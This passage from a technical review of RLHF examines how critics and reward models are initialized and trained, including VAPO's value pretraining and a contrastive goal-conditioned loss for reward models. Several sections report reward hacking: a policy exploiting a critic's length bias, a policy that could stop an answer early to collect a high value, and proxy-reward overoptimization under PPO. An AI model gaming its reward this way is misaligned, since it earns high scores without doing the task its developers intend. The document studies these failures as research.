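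*VAPO* (2025), which ByteDance published a month later, includes that run. VAPO adds five changes to VC-PPO's two and also uses a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its average score on AIME 2024 is 60, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. With only value pretraining removed, the score is 11, and the answers collapse as they do in ordinary PPO. With only decoupled GAE removed, it is 33. The copied reward model is therefore a very poor critic for this task until it has been retrained. Just 50 steps of retraining prevented the collapse, and VAPO still starts its critic from the reward model.

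One of VAPO's additions also shows how much a retrained critic can contribute. It sets the policy's $\lambda$ according to the length $l$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

GAE looks ahead roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens, which under this formula is always 5% of the answer. For an 8,000-token answer, $\lambda$ is 0.9975 and GAE looks ahead about 400 tokens, compared with 20 when $\lambda$ is 0.95. Without this change, VAPO's score falls to 45. Even with it, the advantages for most of the answer depend almost entirely on changes in the critic's forecasts, because the final reward is too far away. The policy could hardly have improved so much if those forecasts had been meaningless.

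### What the critic had to learn

During value pretraining, VC-PPO's value loss drops quickly at first and then declines slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast stage as "range alignment", in which the critic's outputs move to the right scale. They call the slow stage "knowledge injection" and think the critic is then learning which tokens help.

A simple calculation supports the first interpretation. Suppose that one answer in five is correct and the copied critic outputs −4 for every prefix. Its mean squared error is 12.2. If it learns to output the average reward, −0.6, for every prefix, the error falls by about 95%, to 0.64, but the critic still doesn't distinguish between prefixes. Learning to do so can reduce only the remaining 0.64.

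For the second interpretation, Yuan and colleagues compare policies after 100 steps of reinforcement learning that began from critics with different amounts of pretraining:

| Value pretraining | AIME, one attempt | GPQA (science questions) | Codeforces (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 20.6% | 43.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 steps | 30.1% | 48.5% | 8.6% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 48.4% | 8.9% |

The improvement between 50 and 100 steps suggests the critic was still learning something useful. Yuan and colleagues suspect the longest pretraining caused overfitting, but this explanation is uncertain because only the single-attempt AIME score clearly got worse.

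If the head could have read accurate values from the copied hidden states, training could have adjusted the head and finished soon after the fast stage. The long slow stage suggests that much of the necessary information was missing or hard to extract. But the shape of the loss curve is weak evidence, because a critic copied from the language model might produce a similar curve, and Yuan and colleagues don't show that comparison.

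Value pretraining also differs from a probe because it updates every layer, so the critic can learn new features. The reward model learned to predict preferences, but the critic has to predict whether a rule will mark a mathematics answer correct. A reward model could therefore encode accurate forecasts of its own final score and still need a lot of training to forecast this other reward.

### Reward models compared with other starting points

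A better test starts one critic from the reward model and another from the language model that the reward model was trained from, then trains both on the reward model's scores. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes such a comparison, with a reward model built from a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. In their standard set-up, InternLM2's developers copy only the reward model's feature extractor into the critic, leaving out its linear head.

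The critic initialized from the reward model had a higher loss for the first few iterations. After about 20 iterations, its loss was consistently lower and the policy earned higher rewards. The developers suggest that this critic started poorly because scoring answers differs from predicting returns, and that it did better later because it captured the assessment criteria better.

This is the best evidence in this literature that preference training leaves information in the hidden states that is useful to a critic, but that information need not be a forecast. Near the end of an answer, most of the text that determines the score is already there, so a network that can judge finished answers would start with an advantage at those positions without predicting anything about distant ones. Reporting the critic's loss by position would help distinguish this ability from forecasting.

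An earlier comparison, in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), found no lasting benefit. The paper reports that PPO on 7-billion-parameter Chinese models converged to similar results from both starting points, and that the choice affected only numerical stability early in training. It also notes that a reward model is an imperfect starting point because it is trained to score whole answers, while a critic must give feedback at every token. Training the critic before PPO did make the policy's training steadier. The two comparisons might disagree because InternLM2's reward model was trained on up to 2.4 million preference pairs, and the Chinese reward model in the 2023 paper on about 30,000.

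Starting the critic from a reward model can also help when training uses a different reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) trained language models with rewards for verifiably correct answers and found that starting the critic from a general reward model gave the highest score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a higher average across tests. Including the reward model's scores in the reward gave worse results than using correctness alone. Because a general reward model worked as a starting point here, the mismatch between preferences and mathematical correctness cannot by itself explain why ordinary PPO collapsed in the VC-PPO experiments. Answer length and the choice of $\lambda$ probably also matter.

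Nikulkov trained a policy with $\lambda = 1$ and answers of at most 1,024 tokens. His critic, copied from an ordinary reward model, took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, but the policy did not collapse. Freezing the policy for the first 25 steps to give the critic time to improve made the final policy worse, because the policy learned nothing from those answers. Value pretraining, which VAPO needed, therefore wasted data here. One would expect this if a bad critic only adds noise at $\lambda = 1$.

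Other work changes the order of training. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) trains a value model in advance on answers from several policies, then uses it instead of a reward model to guide the policy. With an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model, the results were very close to those of standard PPO. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) freezes a critic that PPO has trained on mathematics and uses its calibrated value as the only reward for further training. The policy at first did better than one trained with the correct answers, but lost the gain by exploiting a bias towards certain lengths in the critic's scores. Correcting the scores for length and then converting them to a yes-or-no reward stopped this. Even a critic trained on actual returns can therefore have errors related to length, though this one was still useful.

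*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) has the design closest to a probe. It trains a reward model on preferences in the ordinary way, freezes the feature extractor and reward head, and then trains a separate value head to predict a specified policy's expected return. Since the hidden states stay fixed, the value head can use only what preference training and the earlier language model training left there. But the value head is trained only on prompts, so it could do well by learning which prompts are easy for the policy, without being able to tell a good start to an answer from a bad one.

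## Training hidden states to act as goal-conditioned values: the method

Nath and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, add a second loss to the reward model, intended to make the hidden state at each token reflect how likely the answer is to end well. Ordinary preference training does not target any particular content in the hidden states partway through an answer, so a critic that starts from them has only whatever information they happen to contain.

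Nath and colleagues took the idea from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where the value of a state is the chance of reaching a stated goal from it, usually discounted by delay. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network can learn such a value without predicting rewards. It only has to learn to distinguish states that actually follow a given state from random ones. Nath and colleagues cite this result as the reason their hidden states approximate a Q-function, but their training differs from the proof's assumptions in several ways.

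### A value function from a classifier

The proof begins by turning a value into a probability. Suppose that a robot in state $s$ takes action $a$, and that it earns a reward of $1-\gamma$ at every later step it spends in the goal state $g$. With $\gamma$ as the discount factor, the Q-function is

$$Q_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}\,P(s_{t+k}=g \mid s,a)$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$ add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over delays, called the geometric distribution. If we draw a delay $k$ from this distribution, the chance that the robot is at $g$ after $k$ steps is $Q_g(s,a)$. We write this chance as $p(g \mid s,a)$.

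The next step trains a classifier. It receives $s$, $a$ and some other state, and has to decide whether that state is a real future of $(s,a)$, sampled as above, or a random state from the whole dataset. Half the examples are real and half random. The classifier computes a score $f$ and outputs $\sigma(f)$ as the probability that the state is real. For a particular goal $g$, real examples turn up in proportion to $p(g \mid s,a)$ and random ones in proportion to $p(g)$, the overall frequency of $g$. The best possible output is the real share of the total:

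$$\sigma(f^*) = \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g \mid s,a) + p(g)}$$

For any score, $\sigma(f)/(1-\sigma(f)) = e^f$, so the best score satisfies

$$e^{f^*(s,a,g)} = \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)} = \frac{Q_g(s,a)}{p(g)}$$

The score is therefore the logarithm of a density ratio, which compares how often the goal follows this action with how often it occurs in general. Multiplying $e^{f^*}$ by $p(g)$ gives the Q-function.

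Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$. If the robot goes left, it reaches the goal in two steps 80% of the time and stays there, and otherwise it never arrives. The sampled delay is at least two steps half the time, so the Q-value of going left is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If the robot goes right, it reaches the goal in two steps only 20% of the time, which gives a Q-value of 0.10. The goal makes up 5% of all states in the data:

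| Action | Q-value | Frequency of goal | Ratio | Classifier output | Score $f^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.89 | 2.08 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Both scores depend on the same goal frequency, so the robot can choose between actions without an estimate of that frequency. Scores for different goals are not comparable because their frequencies can differ. For example, a rare goal that makes up 0.1% of the data and has a Q-value of 0.01 gets a ratio of 10 and a score of 2.30, although going left is 40 times more likely to reach the first goal.

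Eysenbach and colleagues compute the score as a dot product, $f = \phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g)$, where one network produces a vector for the state and action and another produces a vector for the goal. The value function is then a relation between two learned representations. In simulated robot tasks, their method was the only one tested that learned to move an object from one bin to another. In a maze of nine rooms, a linear probe on their representations predicted the length of the shortest path to the goal more accurately than probes on features from a standard reinforcement learning algorithm or a random network.

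The values are those of the policy that collected the data. In these experiments that policy pursued many goals, and the classifier learns how often it reached $g$, regardless of which goal it was pursuing. A goal that the robot could easily reach but rarely did would therefore have a low value.

The form of the loss also matters. A common alternative trains the network to pick the real future out of a list. The scores that minimize this loss can include an arbitrary extra term for each state and action, so the highest-scoring action need not be the best one. Eysenbach and colleagues add a penalty to keep that term small. Nath and colleagues use the yes-or-no form, which does not have this problem.

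### The loss for a reward model

For text, one hidden state can represent both the state and the action, because it reflects the prefix and the token just added. Nath and colleagues use the top-layer hidden states. The Bradley-Terry loss affects these directly only at the EOS token, while the added loss affects them at tokens throughout the answer.

Each preference pair supplies four tokens, chosen at random:

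- a source token at position $i$ in the preferred answer, and a later token at position $j$ in the same answer as its positive goal;
- another source token at position $m$ in the preferred answer, and any token at position $n$ in the dispreferred answer as its negative goal.

The score is the cosine similarity of the two hidden states. This is their dot product divided by their lengths, so it measures only whether they point the same way. Writing $h^w$ for hidden states in the preferred answer and $h^l$ for those in the dispreferred one, the contrastive loss is

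$$L_C = -\log\sigma\big(\cos(h^w_i, h^w_j)\big) - \log\big(1-\sigma(\cos(h^w_m, h^l_n))\big), \qquad i<j$$

The paper's formula omits the minus signs, which are needed because the total loss is minimized. The total loss is $L = L_R + \lambda L_C$, where $L_R$ is the Bradley-Terry loss. Nath and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gave steadier training than 0.1 or 0.9.

Their own illustration uses "ten" as the source token, "subtract" as the positive goal and "add" as the negative goal. A pair of answers that would fit is:

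- Preferred: "Start with ten, then subtract three to get seven."
- Dispreferred: "Start with ten, then add three to get thirteen."

Suppose both source tokens are "ten", whose hidden state has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the hidden state at "subtract" and 0.4 with the one at "add". The first term of the contrastive loss is 0.44 and the second is 0.91, for a total of 1.35. If the reward head scores the two complete answers 2.0 and 0.5, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.20, and the joint loss is 0.20 + 0.5 × 1.35 = 0.88. Training then turns the hidden state at "ten" towards the one at "subtract" and away from the one at "add", moves those two hidden states as well, and widens the gap between the final scores.

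No token needs a label of its own, because the preference between the complete answers determines which goals are positive and which are negative.

After training, Nath and colleagues need a goal for answers that have no preferred version to compare with. They take the hidden state at the last token of every preferred answer in the training set and average them:

$$h_g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y_w} h(y_w)$$

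The method defines a token's Q-value as the cosine between $h_g$ and the hidden state at that token. To steer a language model's style, it builds the goal from 20 highly rated answers.

### Where the derivation stops applying

Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the goal they use after training differs from the goals used in training. They do not examine the other departures from the proof, so the analysis of those below is not theirs.

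| | Eysenbach and colleagues | Nath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Any state and action in the data | A token in a preferred answer |
| Positive goal | A later state, with shorter delays more likely | Any later token in the same answer, all equally likely |
| Negative goal | A random state from all the data | A token in the dispreferred answer to the same prompt |
| Networks | One for sources, one for goals | The same one for both |
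| Score | Dot product, any size | Cosine, from −1 to 1 |
| Goal when used | A single state | An average of final hidden states |

The cosine limits how strong a prediction the network can express. It lies between −1 and 1, so the density ratio it implies lies between $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and the classifier's output lies between 27% and 73%. In the robot example, going left has a ratio of 8, but even the maximum cosine of 1 implies a Q-value of only 0.14 instead of 0.40. Going right, with a ratio of 2, would still rank lower, but a third action with a ratio of 4 would tie with going left.

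Eysenbach and colleagues leave the dot product unbounded and report that scaling the vectors to a fixed length made their method worse. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PRTS*, a system for controlling robots from written instructions, do fix the lengths but then multiply by a learned factor, which restores the range. Nath and colleagues' loss has no such factor. (A related complaint comes from Shah, Wang and Yan, in *Augmenting Large Reasoning Models with Contrastive Goal-Conditioned RL*, who found even an ordinary dot product too limited to compare steps of reasoning with goals.)

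How future states are sampled changes what the value means. With geometric delays and $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting in Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, the average delay is 100 steps from every position. With Nath and colleagues' sampling, the average delay in a 500-token answer is about 200 tokens from token 100 and about 50 from token 400. No single discount factor produces this pattern. The classifier would still learn a density ratio, but it would be based on the probability that a randomly chosen later token is the goal.

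This departure is probably harmless, because RLHF normally doesn't discount future rewards. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) still describes geometric delays as the standard choice in contrastive reinforcement learning, but there the agent is usually meant to reach its goal soon. The undiscounted value of an answer depends only on how it ends, so always using the last token as the positive goal would match it most closely. Nath and colleagues tried something similar, taking goals only from the last tenth of each answer, but did not adopt it.

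Using only preferred answers as sources is a more serious change. Consider again prefixes A and B, which end well 70% and 20% of the time. Each prefix now appears as a source only in answers that ended well, so its positive goals all come from successful continuations. A model trained on these positive pairs alone could not learn that B usually fails. At most, it could learn what successful answers look like after each prefix.

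PRTS learns a goal-conditioned value for robots from expert demonstrations, all of which succeed. The goal is the written instruction, which stays the same at every step, so Zhang and colleagues cannot sample later goals. Instead, they give more weight to steps near the end of the task. They show that the best score then falls in proportion to the number of steps remaining, by about 0.01 per step at $\gamma = 0.99$. This is a correct discounted value, but because the data contain no failures, it measures progress through the task.

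Nath and colleagues' data also includes failed answers, so a model trained with their loss can learn more than progress, but only through the negative goals. These goals change the denominator of the ratio. In the original proof, the denominator is the frequency of a state in the whole dataset. Here it is the frequency of a token and its preceding text among dispreferred answers to the same prompt. The ratio therefore compares preferred answers with dispreferred ones, and multiplying it by the goal's general frequency no longer gives the chance of reaching that goal.

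Because the same network encodes both sources and goals, the score, a cosine between hidden states, is also the same in both directions. An unfinished answer can become a finished one but not the reverse, so the cosine cannot represent reachability itself. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid this by using two networks.

### A shortcut in the loss

The source and goal come from the same answer in every positive pair and from different answers in every negative pair. A network can therefore reduce the loss by identifying which answer a token belongs to, perhaps from the answer's wording or method, without evaluating whether the answer is good.

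The formula shows how far this shortcut goes. Compare three networks:

| Hidden states | Cosine within the preferred answer | Cosine between answers | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated directions everywhere | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| A separate direction for each answer | 1 | 0 | 1.01 |
| One direction for preferred answers, the opposite for dispreferred ones | 1 | −1 | 0.63 |

Recognizing the answer achieves half of the possible reduction, but no more. If the two answers are independent samples and their hidden states have the same distribution whether or not people preferred them, the average cosine between the answers cannot be negative. Only information about quality, or something correlated with it in the data, can push the average cosine below zero.

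The network therefore learns value mostly from the second term of the loss. The Bradley-Terry loss probably also discourages the network from relying on the shortcut alone, because it has to separate the same final hidden states by quality.

### What the similarity can estimate

The ideal network in the table's last row has information about how every answer ends. In practice, the outcome is still uncertain at an early token, and similar prefixes appear in both preferred and dispreferred answers. When such a prefix belongs to a preferred answer, training turns its hidden state towards those of other tokens in that answer, including the last. Training turns the hidden state away from the preferred answer's hidden states when the prefix belongs to a dispreferred answer. The hidden state ends up somewhere in between, depending on how often each case occurs.

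If preferred answers to different prompts share a common direction, the similarity to that direction can act as a classifier score in its own right. Its best value for a prefix $s$ of prompt $x$ is the log ratio of how often the prefix occurs in preferred and dispreferred answers. Suppose that the pairs come from random correct and incorrect answers to each prompt. With $V$ as the chance of a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

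$$\log\frac{P(s \mid x,\text{preferred})}{P(s \mid x,\text{dispreferred})} = \log\frac{V(s)}{1-V(s)} - \log\frac{V(x)}{1-V(x)}$$

A classifier can learn the left side from the pairs. The right side is the log-odds of success after the prefix minus the log-odds at the prompt, so it measures how much the text so far has raised or lowered the chance of success. This resembles an advantage for the whole prefix, expressed in log-odds.

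In the earlier example, the policy begins with A or B equally often and succeeds 45% of the time overall. Prefix A starts 78% of the correct answers and 27% of the incorrect ones, so its log ratio is 1.05. Prefix B starts 22% of the correct answers and 73% of the incorrect ones, so its log ratio is −1.19. Both values are just outside the range of a cosine, so a cosine would score the prefixes 1 and −1. These scores rank A and B correctly, but a prefix that succeeded 95% of the time would also score 1, the same as A.

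In principle, this is a forecast, because the outcome of the complete answer determines how often a prefix appears on each side. A clumsy opening that usually leads to a correct answer would therefore score well.

However, the similarity can't be compared across prompts as a forecast of correctness. Suppose 5% of answers to a hard prompt are correct, and a prefix raises the chance to 10%. The log ratio is +0.75. If 90% of answers to an easy prompt are correct and a prefix lowers the chance to 80%, the log ratio is −0.81. The second answer is eight times as likely to be correct but has the lower similarity. Nath and colleagues use a cutoff at zero to discard answers, which would separate prefixes that have raised an answer's chance of being correct from those that have lowered it.

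Averaging the goals tends to cancel out features specific to one problem or one answer. This should leave the direction that preferred answers share, and so weaken the shortcut. But training never compares a token with this average, and averaging changes the scale of the cosines. If all the final hidden states have the same length and an average cosine of 0.25 with one another, a token's cosine with their average is twice its average cosine with the individual states. The sign stays the same, so the cutoff at zero keeps its meaning better than any particular cosine value does.

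Nath and colleagues define their Q-function for a policy $\pi$ but don't specify the policy, so it has to be inferred from the training data. For mathematics, they use 257,584 pairs of solutions to 12,518 problems, all written by the language model Mixtral-8x7B, and the preferred solution in each pair is correct. The similarity is therefore best interpreted as a bounded estimate of how a prefix changes Mixtral's odds of reaching the correct answer. Nath and colleagues then apply it to solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model, whose chances from the same prefix may differ. For general conversation, they train on HH-RLHF, so the relevant policy is the mixture of assistants that wrote its replies, and the outcome is a crowd worker's choice instead of a correct answer.

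## Training hidden states to act as goal-conditioned values: the results

Nath and colleagues presented their method in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and tested it on mathematics problems and dialogue. They mainly compare two reward models that start from the same language model and train on the same pairs. One uses only the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other adds the contrastive loss.

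### Finished solutions

In the mathematics experiments, both reward models start from a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model, which solves problems by writing and running Python code. The labels on the training pairs record which solution is correct, not which one a person preferred. These labels are probably much more consistent than human choices, so the results may not carry over to ordinary preference data.

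CodeLlama then wrote one solution to each test problem, and Nath and colleagues measured how well the final scores separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. The training problems came from GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Five other test sets were new to the reward models.

| AUROC of the final score | GSM8K | MATH | Average of the five new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.805 | 0.618 | 0.797 |
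| With the contrastive loss | 0.852 | 0.708 | 0.835 |

The contrastive model did better on all seven sets. However, with one solution per problem, AUROC always compares solutions to different problems, so a reward model could score higher just by detecting which problems are hard.

A second experiment shows that this explanation is incomplete. Nath and colleagues had each reward model rank 50 solutions to each problem. On MATH, 40.2% of all the solutions were correct, compared with 43.8% of the ordinary model's top choices and 51.7% of the contrastive model's. On GSM8K, the corresponding figures were 74.9%, 80.8% and 84.6%. The added loss improved the ranking of finished solutions, although ranking them doesn't require a forecast.

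### Unfinished solutions

To test the score as a forecast, Nath and colleagues read it at every tenth of a solution's length and measured how well it separated solutions that ended correctly from the rest. For GSM8K and MATH, they averaged the AUROC over 50 sets of sampled solutions. The AUROC tends to rise for both models as more of the solution becomes available. The contrastive model's AUROC is higher at most lengths and climbs fairly steadily, while the ordinary model's fluctuates more. The pattern is similar on the five new datasets.

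These curves are evidence that the contrastive model's scores partway through a solution are more useful, but they again compare solutions to different problems, and the experiment has no baseline that scores the question alone. A score that measured the quality of the text so far would also produce a rising curve.

A filtering experiment avoids the first difficulty. Nath and colleagues took 50 solutions to each problem and discarded any in which even one token had a negative Q-value, where the Q-value is the cosine between the token's hidden state and the averaged goal. They then held a majority vote among the remaining answers.

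| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over all 50 solutions | 84.8% | 55.6% |
| Majority vote after filtering | 86.0% | 59.6% |
| Solutions discarded | 35.9% | 65.6% |
| Share correct before filtering | 74.9% | 40.2% |
| Share correct after filtering | 84.0% | 52.0% |
| Tokens saved by stopping at the first negative Q-value | 25.5% | 55.6% |

The higher share of correct solutions could come partly from discarding more solutions to hard problems. A majority vote only counts solutions to the same problem, so the gain of four percentage points on MATH is better evidence that the Q-values separate good solutions from bad ones.

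The separation is modest, though. Judging from the figures, the filter discards about 56% of the correct MATH solutions and 72% of the incorrect ones. A vote among the five solutions with the highest final scores does just as well, with 59.7% on MATH and 86.2% on GSM8K. Unlike the vote, the Q-values could be used to abandon a solution before the language model has finished writing it.

If the discarded MATH solutions have typical lengths, the savings also imply that the filter acts about 15% of the way through, at the first negative Q-value. Hidden states near the start of a solution therefore seem to contain useful information about how it will end. This is the paper's best evidence that hidden states forecast the outcome, but some solutions may already contain a visible mistake by that point.

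In the paper's examples, the Q-value often drops at such a mistake. One problem describes a dance class in which 20% of the students take contemporary dance and 25% of the remaining students take jazz. The Q-value falls when the solution adds the two percentages. A forecast should fall there, but so should a judgment of the work so far. In other examples, the Q-values are noisy and do not locate the error.

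The choice of goal affects the results. When Nath and colleagues built the goal from randomly chosen tokens instead of final ones, the filtered vote's score on MATH fell from 59.6% to 57.3%. Goals built from incorrect solutions also worked worse. So the direction the filter uses is related to correctness, not just to whether text looks like a solution.

Nath and colleagues did not compute Q-values from the ordinary reward model's hidden states. They could have averaged that model's final hidden states for correct solutions and compared the hidden states at earlier tokens with the average, perhaps with a different cutoff. Without this comparison, we can tell from the filter that useful information is present after contrastive training, but not whether the contrastive loss put it there. Some of it might have come from ordinary preference training or the original CodeLlama model.

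### How the head connects Q-values to scores

Nath and colleagues tried both a linear and a multilayer reward head and measured the correlation between the reward score and the Q-value partway through GSM8K solutions:

| Share of the solution written | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Multilayer head | 0.870 | 0.908 | 0.921 | 0.915 |

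With a linear head, the reward score and the Q-value are almost the same measurement. Both are weighted sums of the hidden state's entries, though the Q-value, as a cosine, is also divided by the lengths of the hidden state and goal vectors. If the hidden states have similar lengths and the head's weights point in roughly the same direction as the goal, the score and the Q-value will rise and fall together. Training encourages this alignment because the contrastive loss tends to create a direction that separates preferred final states from dispreferred ones, which the head needs to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss.

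The Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain the scores of prefixes. The contrastive loss constrains their hidden states, and because a linear head computes the scores from those states, it indirectly constrains the scores too. The AUROC curves for unfinished solutions and the filtering results therefore measure largely the same information and are not fully independent pieces of evidence.

A multilayer head can transform the hidden state before scoring it, which weakens the connection between the scores and the Q-values. The squared correlations imply that a linear function of the Q-values leaves 15% to 24% of the variance in the scores unexplained, compared with 2% to 3% for the linear head. The weaker connection slightly lowers accuracy, with AUROC falling from 0.852 to 0.832 on GSM8K and from 0.708 to 0.693 on MATH, but both figures remain above those of the ordinary model.

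### Reward hacking and PPO

Nath and colleagues see the close correlation as a possible cause of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing the task well. An unfinished solution can have a high value because it is likely to end correctly. If the reward model still gave the unfinished solution a high score when a policy stopped there, the policy would be rewarded without answering the question.

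Suppose a prefix leads to a correct answer 70% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If stopping at the prefix gave a reward of 0.70, the average reward would be the same as for finishing, so the policy would have no incentive to finish. If the reward model overrated the prefix at 0.80, stopping would give a higher reward. A value function that also serves as the reward thus needs some way to distinguish incomplete answers from complete ones. The EOS token might provide it, since the Bradley-Terry loss trains the score there. But the correlations come from tokens in the middle of solutions, so they do not show what happens when an EOS token arrives too soon.

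The main PPO experiment used each reward model to train the same CodeLlama policy. It used the reward scores and not the Q-values as a separate signal. These are average accuracies over four runs, except for the untrained policy:

| Policy | GSM8K | MATH | Average of the five new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 75.9% | 43.6% | 75.3% |
| DPO | 80.1% | 44.8% | 73.7% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 79.3% | 43.4% | 74.9% |
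| PPO, contrastive reward model | 80.5% | 45.1% | 77.6% |

The contrastive reward model improved average accuracy, weighted by test set size, by 1.7 percentage points over the ordinary one. Nath and colleagues suspect that this gain is smaller than the gain in AUROC because the reward models were trained on pairs from Mixtral rather than on the policy's own solutions.

To look for reward hacking, they also ran PPO for five passes through the training prompts. Accuracy, averaged over the seven sets, rose between the first and fifth passes instead of collapsing. It went from 72.9% to 74.2% with the contrastive reward model and from 71.3% to 72.9% with the ordinary one, so five passes with the ordinary model gave the same accuracy as one pass with the contrastive model.

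Nath and colleagues conclude that the policy did not exploit the reward model, and suggest that PPO's low learning rate prevented large changes in the policy's behaviour. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy and some continued training on correct solutions probably helped too. The result is somewhat reassuring about this set-up, but longer or less constrained training could still produce a policy that stops early.

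### Dialogue

For dialogue, Nath and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The contrastive loss raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 68.2% to 70.5%. With about 8,550 test pairs, sampling error would not easily explain the difference. However, Khanov and colleagues' ordinary reward model was more accurate on HH-RLHF than either of these models, so better ordinary training might have raised accuracy as much.

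This is their only dialogue experiment that compares the two reward models directly. It covers only complete answers, so a reward model could do better on it without getting better at predicting how an unfinished reply will turn out. The experiment does show that the loss can help when labels come from human choices.

In a second experiment, Nath and colleagues used hidden states to steer Llama 3 as it generated text. They averaged the hidden states of 20 responses that annotators had rated highly for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. A search procedure then scored each possible continuation by combining its probability under the language model with its cosine similarity to this average. The baseline search used the confidence of a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on the same 20 responses.

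GPT-4 preferred the steered response for helpfulness in 54.8% of comparisons, for correctness in 56.1%, for coherence in 58.3% and for complexity in 60.8%. This kind of steering uses the cosine similarity of unfinished text to good responses, so it comes closer to testing for values than the accuracy on HH-RLHF does. But the experiment doesn't compare it with steering that uses hidden states from an ordinary reward model or the original Llama 3 model. Similarity to good responses could also favour their style, even if it didn't predict how a response would end.

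The examples give some reason for caution about GPT-4's ratings of correctness. When asked about pounds and ounces, the steered model wrongly wrote that the pound belongs to the metric system. The paper presents this as the correct response because the fine-tuned model made a worse mistake, describing an ounce as a unit of volume.

### Would another auxiliary loss work as well?

An extra loss can improve a reward model's final scores without teaching it values. It might give the network more information about correctness, or it might stop preference training from damaging useful features of the original language model. Nath and colleagues tried several versions of their loss, which help to separate these explanations:

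| Contrastive loss | GSM8K | MATH | Average of the five new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 | 0.618 | 0.797 |
| Standard version | 0.852 | 0.708 | 0.835 |
| Random goals | 0.801 | 0.626 | 0.767 |
| Goals from the last tenth of the solution | 0.841 | 0.696 | 0.789 |
| Sources and goals from the last tenth | 0.829 | 0.643 | 0.828 |

Random goals come from arbitrary solutions, usually to other problems. With these goals, the gain disappears on GSM8K and falls from 0.090 to 0.008 on MATH. Adding a contrastive loss on the hidden states is therefore not enough. The gain seems to depend on comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, which the network can't tell apart by topic.

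This result also weakens the theoretical explanation for the method. The paper first describes only the negative goals as random, but later says that both positive and negative goals are. If only the negative goals are random, this version's loss is closer to the one in Eysenbach and colleagues' proof, where the negative examples come from the whole dataset, yet it gave almost none of the benefit.

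In the last row, sources and goals both come from the last tenth of a solution, so the contrastive loss doesn't directly train the hidden states of earlier tokens. The reward model still keeps about four fifths of the average gain on the five new sets, but only 28% of the gain on MATH. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from better scoring near the end of a solution. Nath and colleagues list a single random seed for training these reward models, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance.

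None of these versions uses correctness labels at the same tokens without a goal. Such a version would test whether the method needs goals or just more supervision partway through an answer.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, improve reward models with no value objective at all. They start from the concern that a new reward head has random weights, so its early training signals can distort the features that the language model has already learned. Their method keeps the original language-model head alongside the reward head. Both heads use the same hidden states, and the total loss is

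$$L = (1-\alpha)L_R + \alpha L_{\text{text}}$$

Here $L_R$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, and $L_{\text{text}}$ trains the language-model head to assign a high probability to the preferred answer. The default weight $\alpha$ is only 0.01. The text loss encourages the hidden states to remain useful for predicting words, but it doesn't train them to predict whether an answer will turn out well.

Yang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 preference pairs and measured how often it scored the preferred answer higher. Two of the tests, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, use prompts and answers unlike those in the training data:

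| Training | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head only, with the body frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary reward model | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| With text loss on preferred answers | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| With text loss on general text | 73.0% | 79.2% | 74.3% |

The general text comes from web pages, books and scientific papers, so it contains no information about which answers people preferred. Yet it improved the reward model almost exactly as much as the preferred answers did. With only 40,000 preference pairs, though, the preferred answers worked better. The reward model scored 78.7% on HHH-Alignment with them, compared with 74.5% with general text and 70.3% for the ordinary model.

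Preserving language-model features can therefore be enough to improve how a reward model judges finished answers. With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training led to a lower score on HHH-Alignment (65.1%) than leaving the body frozen (68.8%). Differences between the hidden states of a reward model and those of its original language model may thus reflect useful information that preference training removed, as well as information it added.

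Yang and colleagues also tried the DPO loss as the extra term. Rafailov and colleagues interpret DPO as learning a Q-function, so this version might have had an advantage if learning values was what helped. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 71.6% on HHH-Alignment, well below the version whose extra term only trained it to predict the preferred answers.

The text loss also helped policies trained with PPO. Yang and colleagues used a separate reward model trained on the full dataset as a stand-in for true preferences. When they ran PPO with ordinary reward models, the policy's score under this stand-in began to fall early in training, even as its score under the reward model used for PPO rose. When the reward models were trained with the text loss, both scores rose. GPT-4o preferred the policies from reward models trained with the text loss in 68% of comparisons for the 2-billion-parameter reward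 model and 73% for a 7-billion-parameter one, on 100 prompts each.

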